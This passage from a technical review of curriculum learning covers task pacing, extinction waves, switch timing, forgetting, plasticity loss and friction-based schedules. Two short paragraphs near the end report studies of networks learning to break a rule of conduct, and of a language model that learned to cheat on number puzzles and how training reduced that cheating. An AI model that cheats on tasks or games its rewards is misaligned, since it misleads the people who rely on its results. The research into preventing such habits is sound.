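We can estimate how long an easier level is worth practising from another experiment, in which Shin and Alvarez-Melis trained networks on one level and then a harder one, and compared them with networks trained only on the harder level. Their fitted averages let us calculate the total training time needed to reach the accuracy that one full stage on the harder level alone would give. With a first stage a fifth of the full length, the networks needed another 0.75 of a stage on the harder level, for a total of 0.95. With a full-length first stage, they needed almost no time on the harder level, but the total was 1.02. When the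 harder level was the hardest one, the totals were 0.98 and 1.24. A short first stage therefore saved about as much time on the harder level as it took, and a long one saved less than it took, although the networks also learned the easier level.

### How much the pace mattered

Shin and Alvarez-Melis then varied the pace of the Wasserstein curriculum on 20 of the scales, at the medium budget. After k of T training steps, the curriculum has covered a fraction

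(k/T)^γ

of its path. With γ = 1 it moves steadily. With γ = 0.1 it passes the halfway point after 0.1% of training, and with γ = 10 only after 93%.

They also varied τ, which sets how strongly the curriculum concentrates on one level at its start and end. With five levels and τ = 0.1, practically all the examples at the end come from the hardest level. With τ = 1, 64% do, and with τ = 10 only 24% do, which is close to an equal mixture. They tested all 81 combinations of nine values of each number, from 0.1 to 10.

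Moderate speeds with smoother endpoints did well across a broad range of settings, including the default of γ = 1 and τ = 1, and no single combination stood out. Training collapsed when the endpoints were very sharp and the pace was either very fast or very slow. With sharp endpoints, a very fast curriculum is almost the same as direct training, and a very slow one leaves hardly any time for hard examples. With smooth endpoints, the learner sees every difficulty level throughout training, so a poor choice of pace does less harm.

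They also tested an automatic rule that spends longer between neighbouring levels whose gradients point in different directions. Compared with the fixed Wasserstein curriculum, it raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points at the small budget and 0.9 at the medium one, but made no difference at the large one.

### Weaker effects after pretraining

The advantage of ordering tasks almost disappeared on real data. Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned three pretrained language models on science and general-knowledge questions, using 12 measures of difficulty such as school grade or question length. The equal mixture had the best overall average for every model at every budget, usually by about a point or less. On the hardest questions, the forward Wasserstein curriculum never beat both the reverse order and the mixture with matched totals.

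The measures of difficulty were noisier here, but pretraining seems to be part of the explanation. In a further experiment, they pretrained a network on a mixture of nine of their synthetic tasks before the main training. With a little pretraining, the forward order beat the reverse order by 13.5 points and the matched mixture by 3.9. With five times as much pretraining, these gaps shrank to 2.3 and 0.2. The equal mixture's accuracy on the hardest level also rose from 84.7% to 93.7%, which left less room for improvement.

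### When is there a pace to choose?

If easy tasks are common enough and the gaps between levels are small, a mixture removes the need to choose a pace. The learner moves up when it is able to, and the designer instead chooses the spacing of the levels and each level's share of the mixture. However, the learner makes extra attempts at tasks that are too easy or too hard for it at the time. A mixture took six times as many attempts in the six-action task and up to 400 times as many in the hallway. A curriculum can still be worthwhile when each attempt uses a lot of resources, but a poorly paced one can easily waste more than it saves.

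When easy tasks are rare in the data, the designer can put them first or raise their share. Abbe and colleagues' results at ρ = 0.5 suggest that raising their share can work just as well. When the gap between two levels is very wide, the designer needs tasks in between, because neither waiting longer nor mixing helps much.

But a mixture works only if one policy can do well on all the tasks. Suppose a designer varies the weights of several reward terms without showing them to the learner. Training on a mixture of these weights is then equivalent, on average, to training on one reward with the average weights. The best policy for that reward may be wrong for the target task, and more training won't correct that. In this case the learner has to finish on the target reward alone, so if it starts on easier rewards, the scheduler has to decide when to switch.

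## What goes wrong when the task changes too early or too late?

A learner that moves to a harder task too early can also lose what it learned on the easier one. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) showed how this happens in a task like the six-action example, but with N actions. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the scheduler makes the task easier by giving the reward after the first k actions.

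In a 2023 preprint of the same work, Tong, Iyer and colleagues set out the learning rule. The learner keeps a value qᵢ for each step, starting at 0, and gets step i right with probability

σ(qᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The fixed bias b (ε in their notation) sets the untrained learner's success rate per step. With ten equally likely options, b is −2.2 and the rate is 10%. Each time the learner gets step i right, it makes the change

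Δqᵢ = η (r + vᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ), with vᵢ₊₁ = σ(qᵢ₊₁ + b) qᵢ₊₁,

where η is the step size. The reward r is 10 on the last step of the current task and 0 on the others. The term vᵢ₊₁ is the value the learner expects from the next step, and it is zero once the sequence is complete.

Their simplest scheduler raises k by one whenever the learner's recent success rate passes a threshold.

### How failures spread backwards

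Suppose the untrained success rate is 15%, η = 0.1, and the learner has mastered five steps, so all five values are close to 10. The scheduler then raises the requirement to six. Getting step five right no longer earns a reward, and the value of step six, q₆, is still 0, so q₅ falls by 10% every time the learner passes step five. After ten failures at step six, q₅ has fallen to 3.5 and the learner gets step five right only 86% of the time. After twenty failures, it gets step five right 38% of the time.

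The loss then moves back through the sequence. The target for q₄ is the value the learner expects from step five, so q₄ begins to fall too, followed by q₃ and the rest. Tong and colleagues call this an extinction wave. In psychology, extinction is the fading of a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. Learning also spreads backward, because the reward reaches the steps one at a time, starting from the last.

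One success at step six doesn't stop the earlier steps from weakening. It raises q₆ from 0 to 1, but v₆ is then only about 0.33, still far below q₅. The learner recovers only if successes at step six come quickly enough. With an untrained success rate of 15%, ten failures in a row happen about one time in five. With a rate of 5%, they happen 60% of the time and weaken the earlier steps more, leaving the learner with a 63% chance of getting step five right. As the earlier steps weaken, the learner reaches step six less often, so it has fewer chances to learn it.

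In simulations, the scheduler that only adds steps worked well when the untrained success rate was high, but failed abruptly and consistently when that rate fell below about 15% per step. If all options are equally likely, this threshold lies between six and seven options per step. Below it, a learner might still have learned the sequence after very many attempts, but by then it had lost the benefit of the curriculum. The six-action task has an untrained success rate of 10% per step, so this scheduler could fail on it. The earlier estimate of 60 attempts assumed that steps stay learned.

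The 15% figure applies to this learner and its settings, and whether extinction happens depends on the learning rule. Plain REINFORCE, which learns nothing from an attempt without a reward, would stall at step six but keep the first five steps. But many practical versions compare each return with an average of past returns, so a failure after a run of successes counts as worse than expected and makes the actions just taken less likely. The tracking inequality showed how a learner under sparse reward can fall behind for good, but it didn't include this loss of old skills.

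### Going back to an easier task

Tong and colleagues then looked for a better scheduler by treating scheduling as a planning problem. The scheduler receives only the learner's successes and failures, not its values, bias or step size, so it keeps many estimates of these and updates them after each round of attempts. It then simulates possible futures to choose whether to lengthen the task by one step, shorten it by one step or leave it unchanged. It is designed to bring the learner past the success threshold on the full task as soon as possible.

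This scheduler repeatedly returned to easier tasks before moving on. It succeeded at an untrained rate of 12%, where the simpler scheduler failed. At 5%, the planning took too much computation to run.

Under the learning rule, going back helps because step five is rewarded again when the task returns to five steps, so q₅ recovers before the wave reaches the start of the sequence. q₆ keeps its gains because attempts at the shorter task end before step six. When the learner returns to the longer task, it therefore starts with a better chance at step six than it had the first time.

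From this behaviour Tong and colleagues drew a simple rule that uses the recent success rate and its trend:

- If the success rate is high, advance.
- If it is lower but the learner is still improving, stay.
- If it is falling, go back.

A search program set the exact cut-offs. Psychologists' "staircase" procedures also go back to an easier task, but when the success rate drops below a fixed level. Under the new rule, a low success rate is acceptable as long as it is rising.

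On sequences of ten steps, the rule did about as well as the planning scheduler wherever both could run. When success rates before training were low, the rule clearly beat the step-adding scheduler and four rules based on learning progress, which favour the task where the learner's score is changing fastest. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since the search program had set the rule's cut-offs on the same kind of task.

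The navigation tests are fairer in this respect, because Tong and colleagues used the new rule there without further tuning. In the first test, a neural network trained with PPO had to follow a broken, winding scent trail and earned a reward only at the end. The trails became longer, more winding and more broken over six levels. Without a curriculum, the learner never earned a reward within about 1,000 rounds of training. The new rule did better than choosing levels at random, which amounts to mixture training, and better than the step-adding scheduler, whose learners forgot more and spent longer at the hardest level. The ranking was the same in a second test, where the learner had to find the source of an odour from occasional whiffs. Each method had five runs in the first test and 15 in the second.

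When difficulty varies continuously, the scheduler also has to set the size of each increase. A large increase can start extinction, but many small ones waste attempts on checking whether the learner is ready. An adaptive version of the rule, which began by shrinking its steps, succeeded on hard tasks where fixed steps led to collapse.

Tong and colleagues describe experiments in which mice train for weeks or months to run down a virtual corridor. Experimenters often have to return a confused mouse to the previous stage of training.

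### What the learner carries across a switch

In the sequence task, the learner carries only its values from one task to the next. A modern learner may also carry a separate policy network, a store of past experience and a setting for how much it explores. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these matter in a curriculum with a single switch.

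In the first stage, simulated robots learned from the task reward alone. In the second stage, the reward became

r = r_task + w · r_behaviour,

where the second term penalized large actions. The curriculum is meant for cases where the full reward misleads an untrained learner. A robot that stands still pays no penalty for moving, so under direct training it may settle for that and never learn the task.

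Switching tasks makes the learner's value estimates wrong. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.8 per step and γ = 0.99, so it values its situation at about 80. If the new task adds a penalty of 0.3 per step, the correct value is about 50. This error may not change the robot's behaviour, because lowering the value of every action by 30 doesn't change their ranking. The switch does harm when the penalty falls unevenly, or when the estimates adjust at different speeds, as in an extinction wave.

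Stored experience remains usable after the switch because only the reward has changed. Freitag and colleagues saved both rewards for every step, so the learner could train on that experience with the new reward.

Exploration often decreases on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the task changes. In the mobile robot tests with the learning method TD3, the random noise added to each action fell from 0.9 to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps. If it fell steadily, the noise was still about 0.6 at step 170,000, the average switch point for this method. After a switch later than step 500,000, the robot would have had to learn the new reward with noise of only 0.1.

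Resetting the networks at the switch between stages substantially reduced performance on three control tasks, while deleting the stored experience made little difference. The first stage therefore helped mainly by training weights that let the robot reach high-reward situations in the second stage.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) repeated this test on two tasks with soft actor-critic and got a different result. Resetting the networks disrupted training only briefly, and the final performance was similar. Deleting the stored experience made the rewards more variable. The results may differ because the 2026 paper introduced the behaviour terms gradually, over 200,000 steps, so a reset network began with almost the pure task reward and could repeat much of the first stage. The 2026 result is also less certain than the 2024 one, because it comes from two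 runs rather than four.

The 2026 curriculum clearly beat direct training on the full reward. The table shows averages over the last 50,000 steps.

| Tests | Measure | Direct training | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 12 control tasks | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 manipulation tasks | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

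The manipulation result is for a weight of 0.25 on the behaviour terms. At a weight of 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum, so learning the task first didn't preserve success when the second reward conflicted strongly with the task.

### How much the switch time mattered

In 2024, Freitag and colleagues compared an automatic switch with switches at fixed times, after an eighth, a third and a half of 2 million steps. The automatic rule switched once the robot's value estimates for its own actions had stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps. It matched or beat the best fixed time and reached good policies sooner. On one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the switch time hardly mattered. All the curricula beat direct training.

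The automatic rule switched early in most tasks. With the full penalty, it switched after about 120,000 steps on the pole, 290,000 on a running robot and 303,000 on a finger spinning an object. Switch times varied a lot on tasks the robots struggled to learn, and some runs never reached the threshold.

The 2026 experiments tested fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps and three automatic rules on five tasks. All gave similar results except the switch at 250,000 steps, which did worse but still beat direct training. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the first stage must be long enough for the robot to learn the task, but that the exact time of the switch makes little difference after that. An immediate change of reward worked almost as well as a gradual one.

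These curricula probably tolerate a wide range of switch times because the task reward remains part of the full reward. A robot that completes the task is still rewarded for it after the switch, so it need not lose its old behaviour. Even though their curriculum kept the task reward, Freitag and colleagues saw some policies get worse in the second stage after succeeding in the first. In the sequence task, by contrast, the reward for the first five steps stops completely.

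The automatic rule they preferred in 2026 changes the task once the task reward has stopped rising and is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. The second condition prevents a switch during the flat period before learning starts. But learning can also pause later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes learners on a grid whose policies stayed the same for long periods and then changed abruptly. One of these policies always headed for the top left corner, wherever the goal was. A scheduler that treated this plateau as the end of learning would change the task before the learner had discovered that the goal's position matters.

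### Staying too long

The most obvious problem with switching late is lost training time, as in the very slow, sharply focused curricula of Shin and Alvarez-Melis. On the pole task, a switch halfway through training would have come about 880,000 steps after the automatic one.

Extra practice isn't always wasted, though. If a task uses the same skill a hundred times, improving the skill's reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of a faultless attempt from 37% to 90%. If the task uses the skill only six times, the same improvement raises that chance from 94% to 99%.

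Long practice can also reduce exploration. A learner that chooses its most likely action 90% of the time tries something else once in ten attempts, while one that chooses it 99.9% of the time does so once in a thousand. If the next task requires a different action, the second learner takes a hundred times as long to find it.

In language models, researchers measure this narrowing by entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens (words or parts of words). *UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the decline in entropy to continued training on tokens that a model has already mastered. When training excluded tokens in correct answers to which the model already gave a probability above 99%, entropy rose in all three models tested, whereas it fell with ordinary training.

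Evidence on whether this narrowing blocks later learning is mixed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work in which early accuracy gains reduced entropy and the low entropy then prevented further gains. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, and that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. It also found that the diversity of the training data affects how entropy changes, so training for a long time on one narrow level may be riskier than doing the same amount of training on a mixture. None of this work varied the length of a curriculum's stages.

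### Forgetting the easy tasks

After a switch, a learner can also forget earlier tasks because it no longer practises them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied this with a network that classified handwritten digits. They first trained it on labelled images in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

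More training on the common digits reduced coverage, the share of images that the network classified correctly at least once in several tries. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, but eventually lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random weights did not show this decline. The more uneven the first stage had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Nguyen and colleagues report a similar trade-off in language models. Hard problems did the most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but long training on them made the model forget easier ones.

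The first stage here used labelled examples, so this isn't quite a reward curriculum. The effect of forgetting also depends on the target task. A model that has to answer questions of every difficulty needs to keep its early skills. So does the learner in the sequence task, because it uses its first actions in every attempt. But a robot that only has to run fast may not need to remember how to run slowly.

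### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: neurons that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar. It also describes 2022 work by Nikishin and colleagues on primacy bias, in which a learner overfits to its earliest experience. One reason is that the store of experience fills up gradually, so the learner trains on early items more often.

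A learner can reuse early experience far more often than late experience. If it draws 128 stored items after every step, it uses an item saved at step t about 128 × ln(T/t) times by step T. Over a million steps, it uses an item from step 10,000 about 590 times and one from step 500,000 about 89 times. Changing the task late makes this imbalance worse. If the task changes at step 500,000, five sixths of the stored experience still comes from the old task at step 600,000.

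Most direct evidence on loss of plasticity comes from continual learning, where a network trains on a long series of tasks, none of which prepares it for the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network on images of digits with random labels, which they replaced for each new task. When the labels changed abruptly, the network's accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they divided each change into 50 small steps, accuracy stayed near perfect throughout. Using only two steps helped much less.

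Liu and Mou's explanation, which also underlies continuation methods, is that a network can follow an optimum that moves in small steps. However, a curriculum usually has far fewer than 50 switches, and its tasks have much more in common than two sets of random labels. The loss was smaller when tasks shared more structure. When Liu and Mou rearranged the pixels of each image and kept the labels, accuracy on new images fell by only about ten percentage points over 100 tasks.

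Switching earlier may not prevent plasticity loss either. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic on three control tasks with added noise and found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more harm than gradual loss of plasticity. Each learner trained on a single task, so the results don't show how the timing of a switch would affect plasticity loss.

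Earlier reward training can also make later learning faster. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a two-turn game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game with several possible targets, including the reverse of the previously rewarded rule. The first copy gained more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points. Copies with no reward training in the game learned about as fast as those whose rewards were unrelated to their answers, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of rewards that depended on the answers. The earlier stage lasted only 64 updates, so the result doesn't rule out harm from much longer training.

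*AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, and many remedies reset parts of the network. In a curriculum, a reset may erase what the first stage was meant to teach, as it did in Freitag and colleagues' 2024 experiments. A less drastic remedy is to raise the learning rate again, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found can restore some of a network's early ability to learn new features. Another is to include some later material from the start, which *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) proposes for language models that train on different kinds of text in sequence. It also found that larger models suffered less from their early data.

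### Do early habits persist?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested directly whether a learner keeps pursuing an old goal after the reward changes. In the first stage, learners earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. In the second stage, a different object earned the reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put each of 108 learners in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

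After the second stage, the learner was still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. Old preferences also interfered with learning new ones. For example, if both goals were red, the learner came to value the second goal's shape much less than if the colour had changed too. Reversing the order of the two goals could substantially change the final preferences. An easy task may therefore teach a learner to rely on a cue that also appears in later tasks, leaving it little reason to learn the cue that matters in the target task.

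These habits persisted partly because the first goal was absent from the second-stage mazes, so the learner lost nothing by being attracted to it. When a new reward directly contradicts the old behaviour, the behaviour can change completely. *Reward Inflation* (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards for a million steps and then rewarded it for running backwards. The learners adapted, and a method intended to keep neurons active sped up their early recovery (p = 0.044, eight runs per condition), though the difference largely disappeared later. Learners with and without the method had the same first stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much that stage slowed them down.

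Stored experience can preserve a habit that the new reward would otherwise remove. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) first trained networks to follow a rule of conduct, then put them in an environment that favoured breaking it. Without replay of earlier experience, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.001 to at least 0.999. With full replay, the probability for one network was still at most 0.0001. Another network with full replay was trained in the opposite order, with 2,000 rounds in the environment that favoured breaking the rule and then 20,000 in the one that taught it. It still broke the rule about 10% of the time, close to the early rounds' 9% share of its total experience. Freitag and colleagues' method reduces this risk by recalculating the reward of every stored step after a switch.

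A bad habit may be easier to prevent than to remove. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model learned to cheat on number puzzles from worked examples before reinforcement learning began. Three measures during reinforcement learning, including penalties for cheating, brought the cheating rate below 20%. Removing the cheating examples from the earlier data instead kept the rate near zero throughout. The model learned this habit by imitation, so the result may not apply to habits taught by an earlier reward.

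## What would the best pace be for a learner we fully understood?

If we knew exactly how a learner responds to each task, we could calculate the best pace instead of searching for it. Tong and colleagues' planning scheduler attempted this while estimating the learner's properties as it went. Two other theories start with a complete model of the learner. One uses a physics formula for changing a system without wasting energy. The other reduces the training of a small network to three equations and solves for the schedule with the lowest final error.

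### Excess work and friction

Pulling a folded molecule open takes a fixed amount of work if the pull is infinitely slow. A faster pull takes more work because the molecule lags behind, and physicists call the difference excess work. Adamczyk and colleagues treat the learner like the lagging molecule and changing the task parameter λ like pulling on it.

They measure the return as the average reward per step plus a bonus for randomness. Let X be the sensitivity of the reward to λ, or ∂r_λ/∂λ. If λ is the weight on a reward in one corner of the grid, X is 1 when the learner is in that corner and 0 otherwise. Excess work is then

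W = ∫ v (X\* − X_t) dt,

where v is the speed at which λ changes, X\* is the average of X under the best policy for the current task, and X_t is its average under the learner's policy. Suppose the best policy spends 60% of its steps in the corner and the learner, still adjusting, spends 40%. Raising the corner's weight by 0.01 then raises the best possible return by 0.006 and the learner's by 0.004, which adds 0.002 to the excess work. So W is the total amount that changes of task add to the gap between the learner and the best policy.

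When the task changes slowly, the learner's lag is roughly proportional to the speed, so X\* − X_t ≈ ζ(λ)v. The factor ζ(λ) is the friction, and the excess work becomes

W ≈ ∫ ζ(λ) v² dt.

Going twice as fast quadruples the rate of excess work but halves the time, so the total doubles.

Adamczyk and colleagues calculate friction from the behaviour of the best policy on a fixed task:

ζ(λ) = (1/α) Σₖ average of (δX₀ δXₖ),

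where α is the temperature, δX is the difference between X and its average, and k counts steps in the environment from 0 upwards. Friction is high when X fluctuates a lot and each fluctuation lasts a long time. If the correlation between fluctuations shrinks by 10% per step, the sum is 10 times the variance of X. If it shrinks by 1% per step, the sum is 100 times the variance.

### How to divide the time

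Now split the path into short pieces of equal length d. If the learner spends time tᵢ on piece i, its speed there is d/tᵢ and the excess work is ζᵢd²/tᵢ. Adding a little time to that piece saves ζᵢd²/tᵢ² per unit of time. In the best schedule this saving must be the same for every piece, since otherwise moving time from one piece to another would help. Therefore tᵢ is proportional to √ζᵢ, and

v ∝ 1/√ζ(λ).

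Sivak and Crooks (2012) derived this rule for physical systems in *Thermodynamic metrics and optimal paths*. Under the rule, excess work builds up at a constant rate and totals (∫√ζ dλ)²/T over a time T.

For example, suppose the path has length 1, the total time is 1, and the friction is 1 on the first half of the path and 9 on the second. The square roots of the friction are 1 and 3, so the best schedule spends a quarter of the time on the first half. The table compares it with other schedules that keep a steady speed within each half.

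| Share of time on the first half | Excess work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 50% (constant speed) | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9.3 |

The first row gives the second half nine times as much time because that half has nine times the friction, but this is no better than constant speed. The share doesn't have to be exactly optimal, since any value between 15% and 35% keeps the excess work below 4.4. Constant speed would also bring the excess work down to 4.0 if training lasted 25% longer.

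The gain is larger when friction is concentrated in a small part of the path. Sivak and Crooks (2016), in *Thermodynamic geometry of minimum-dissipation driven barrier crossing*, showed that constant speed costs more than the best schedule by a factor of

(average of ζ) / (average of √ζ)².

If friction is 100 on a tenth of the path and 1 elsewhere, this ratio is 3. The best schedule then spends just over half the time on that tenth.

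Sivak and Crooks applied the rule to a model of pulling open a folded strand of DNA or RNA. Friction peaked where the molecule was about equally likely to be folded or unfolded. The best schedule was to pull quickly up to that point, wait there for random motion to carry the molecule into the unfolded state, and then pull quickly again. The corresponding advice for a curriculum is to slow down where the best behaviour is changing.

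### Why the path may bend

With several task parameters, friction becomes a matrix, because changing one parameter can affect how far the learner lags in its response to another. The rate of excess work is then Σᵢⱼ ζᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. This has the form of a squared distance, so the best path is the shortest one on a map where high friction lengthens distances. A straight line is guaranteed to be the shortest path only if friction is the same everywhere.

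Adamczyk and colleagues drew such a map for their two-corner grid, letting each weight vary between −1 and 1. When both weights were positive, friction was very high along the line λ₁ = λ₂, where it takes a great many samples to tell which corner the learner should prefer. The high friction disappeared when the weights were negative, because the learner then avoids both corners.

Any path from weights that favor one corner to weights that favor the other has to cross the line λ₁ = λ₂. It can avoid the ridge only by crossing where the weights are zero or negative. In practice, the designer would fade out the first reward before fading in the second. With both weights near zero, the bonus for randomness makes the learner wander, so it can come across the second corner. This is why the bent path lost less return on the grid than the straight one. The comparison used exact calculations on 49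 squares, though, so it doesn't show that a neural network would benefit too.

### Cooling a humanoid

In a larger test, Adamczyk and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with a version of soft actor-critic. They varied only the temperature α, lowering it from 0.2 towards zero. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the best policy as scaling up the reward, so they treated 1/α as the task parameter. They estimated friction from the rewards in the latest 5,000 steps and lowered the temperature more slowly when friction was high.

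Over five runs, this method did better than soft actor-critic's standard automatic adjustment. The standard method dropped the temperature quickly at first, which made the policy almost deterministic, and later had to raise it again. The new method lowered the temperature steadily, and its temperatures varied less between runs.

This result is weak evidence for the 1/√ζ rule. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their method with the automatic adjustment and with two constant temperatures, but not with a simple decline fixed in advance, so the benefit may come from lowering the temperature steadily, whatever the friction. Performance was also similar when they changed the overall speed by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that the exact pace mattered little here. Their formulas are also inconsistent, because for the same measured fluctuations the temperature falls at a rate proportional to α²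 in the text but to about α³ in the pseudocode. Above all, the robot's task stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test a curriculum of different tasks.

### Where the friction rule fails

The molecule model shows why the learner has to stay close to the best policy. The friction formula worked well for low energy barriers, but it failed for high ones when the pull had moved past the barrier while the molecule was still stuck on the other side. A learner that keeps walking to the old corner after the reward has moved has fallen behind in the same way.

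Physicists have found similar problems with fast changes. According to *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025), schedules based on friction can do worse than a straight path at constant speed when changes are fast. Zhong and DeWeese (2024), in *Beyond Linear Response*, add a correction term for fast changes and note that the best schedule may sometimes move backwards. The 1/√ζ rule never moves a single task parameter backwards, because the speed it gives is always positive.

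Friction is also hard to measure where it matters most. *Dynamic Riemannian Geometry of the Ising Model* (2015), a study of a simple model of a magnet, reports accurate estimates everywhere except very near the point where the magnet's state changes abruptly. Sparse reward adds another danger in reinforcement learning. A learner that never reaches the second corner always records X = 0 for that corner's weight, so the fluctuations and the estimated friction are both zero. The rule then sets the highest possible speed even though the learner has not found the corner.

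A more basic problem is that the friction formula leaves out learning. A molecule adjusts to a pull through its own random motion, so the duration of its fluctuations shows how quickly it adjusts. A learner adjusts by updating its policy, which can take millions of steps even if the fluctuations on a fixed task die out within a hundred. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that the learner settles much faster than the task changes, but their formula doesn't include the settling time. Halving the learning rate would slow the learner's adjustment but leave the calculated friction unchanged.

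We can get a friction that includes learning by assuming that the learner always has the policy that was best a time τ ago. Its lag in X is then about τ × v × dX\*/dλ, so

ζ = τ dX\*/dλ.

This friction is high where the best behaviour changes quickly or the learner adapts slowly. The 1/√ζ rule still applies, because its derivation doesn't depend on where the friction comes from. If τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, a learner with a quarter of the learning rate should move through the tasks at half the speed.

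### Training described by three numbers

*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) includes the learning process from the start. It uses a supervised problem that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009. A single-layer network receives a long list of inputs and has to answer yes or no. The right answer depends on a weighted sum of half the inputs. The other half are irrelevant, and the network has to learn which are which. In easy examples, the irrelevant inputs are all zero. In hard examples, they vary randomly with variance Δ = 2, twice that of the relevant inputs.

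When the list of inputs is very long, random variations between examples average out. Three numbers are then enough to predict the whole course of training: the size of the weights on relevant inputs, the size of the weights on irrelevant inputs, and the overlap between the relevant weights and the right ones. The error rate is

1/2 − (1/π) arcsin( m / √(1 + Δq) ),

where m measures how well the direction of the relevant weights matches the right one, from 0 to 1, and q is the squared size of the irrelevant weights divided by that of the relevant ones. A network with perfect relevant weights (m = 1) but equally large irrelevant ones (q = 1) gets every easy example right and 30% of the hard ones wrong. Reducing q to 0.1 cuts the error on hard examples to 13%.

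Mignacco and Mori used a standard method from control theory to find the best order of examples. The program starts with a guessed schedule and simulates training under it. It then works backwards from the final error to calculate how much a small change in each of the three numbers, at each moment, would affect that error. It uses this to choose easy or hard examples at each moment, and repeats these steps until the schedule stops changing. Every schedule had to use equal numbers of easy and hard examples, and the final test was also half easy and half hard.

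### When easy-to-hard loses

With a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. The equations show why both easy phases help. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples, so their weights don't change, and only hard examples can shrink them. Hard examples do this better once the network has learned some of the right rule, which favours starting with easy ones. But hard examples also add noise to the relevant weights, and a final easy phase lets the network improve those weights without that noise.

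When Mignacco and Mori added a strong penalty on large weights, the irrelevant weights shrank without help from the hard examples. The best order was then hard to easy.

They tested the three-phase schedule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph had a second image beside it, which was black in easy examples and random noise in hard ones. A convolutional network saw each of the 50,000 training images once, at a constant learning rate. Over 30 runs, a schedule of 35% easy images, then 50% hard, then 15% easy had a lower error than either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy. Half of the test images were easy, so the result may not carry over to a curriculum that aims only at a hard target task.

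*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) had already analysed the same kind of network, but compared only easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. The researchers tuned the learning rate, the penalty on weights and the size of the initial weights separately for each order. With this tuning, easy-to-hard always beat random order and usually beat hard-to-easy. It made learning faster but barely improved the final accuracy. Hard-to-easy did best when the initial weights were large, which in this model was a sign of poor tuning. Experiments that use the same training settings for every order can therefore favour the wrong order.

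Saglietti and colleagues also studied networks that train repeatedly on the same examples until they converge. The order of the examples then made no difference, because their problem has a single best solution for each set of examples and the network forgets everything but the last set. To preserve the benefit of the first stage, they added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned there. Both orders then beat training on all the examples together, and easy-to-hard nearly always beat hard-to-easy. The benefit was greatest when few of the inputs were relevant. They point to a similar pattern in people, who gained from a curriculum when three quarters of the features were irrelevant but not when all the features mattered.

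### Changing the learning rate too

Mignacco and Mori then used the program to set the learning rate as well as the order. Easy-to-hard became the best order in every case they tried, and the error was much lower than with any constant learning rate. The best learning rate rose at first, then fell gradually, and dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples.

The drop in learning rate replaces the final easy phase. In the equations, the useful part of each update is proportional to the learning rate, while the noise is proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore cuts progress per example to a third but noise to a ninth. The network can then learn from hard examples without degrading its relevant weights. Mignacco and Mori did not test this combined schedule on the photographs.

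The learning rate also matters for experiments that aren't about it. If it falls linearly to zero, the last quarter of training gets only a sixteenth of the learning rate summed over the whole run. A task that appears only in that quarter therefore has little influence on the network, however long training runs.

This effect can reverse the result of a comparison. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs in which language models learned from ordinary web text and then from a limited amount of higher-value text, usually mathematics. With a constant learning rate, the models learned mathematics best when all of it came at the end. Changing only the learning rate schedule, so that the rate fell throughout this stage of training, made it better to start the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text.

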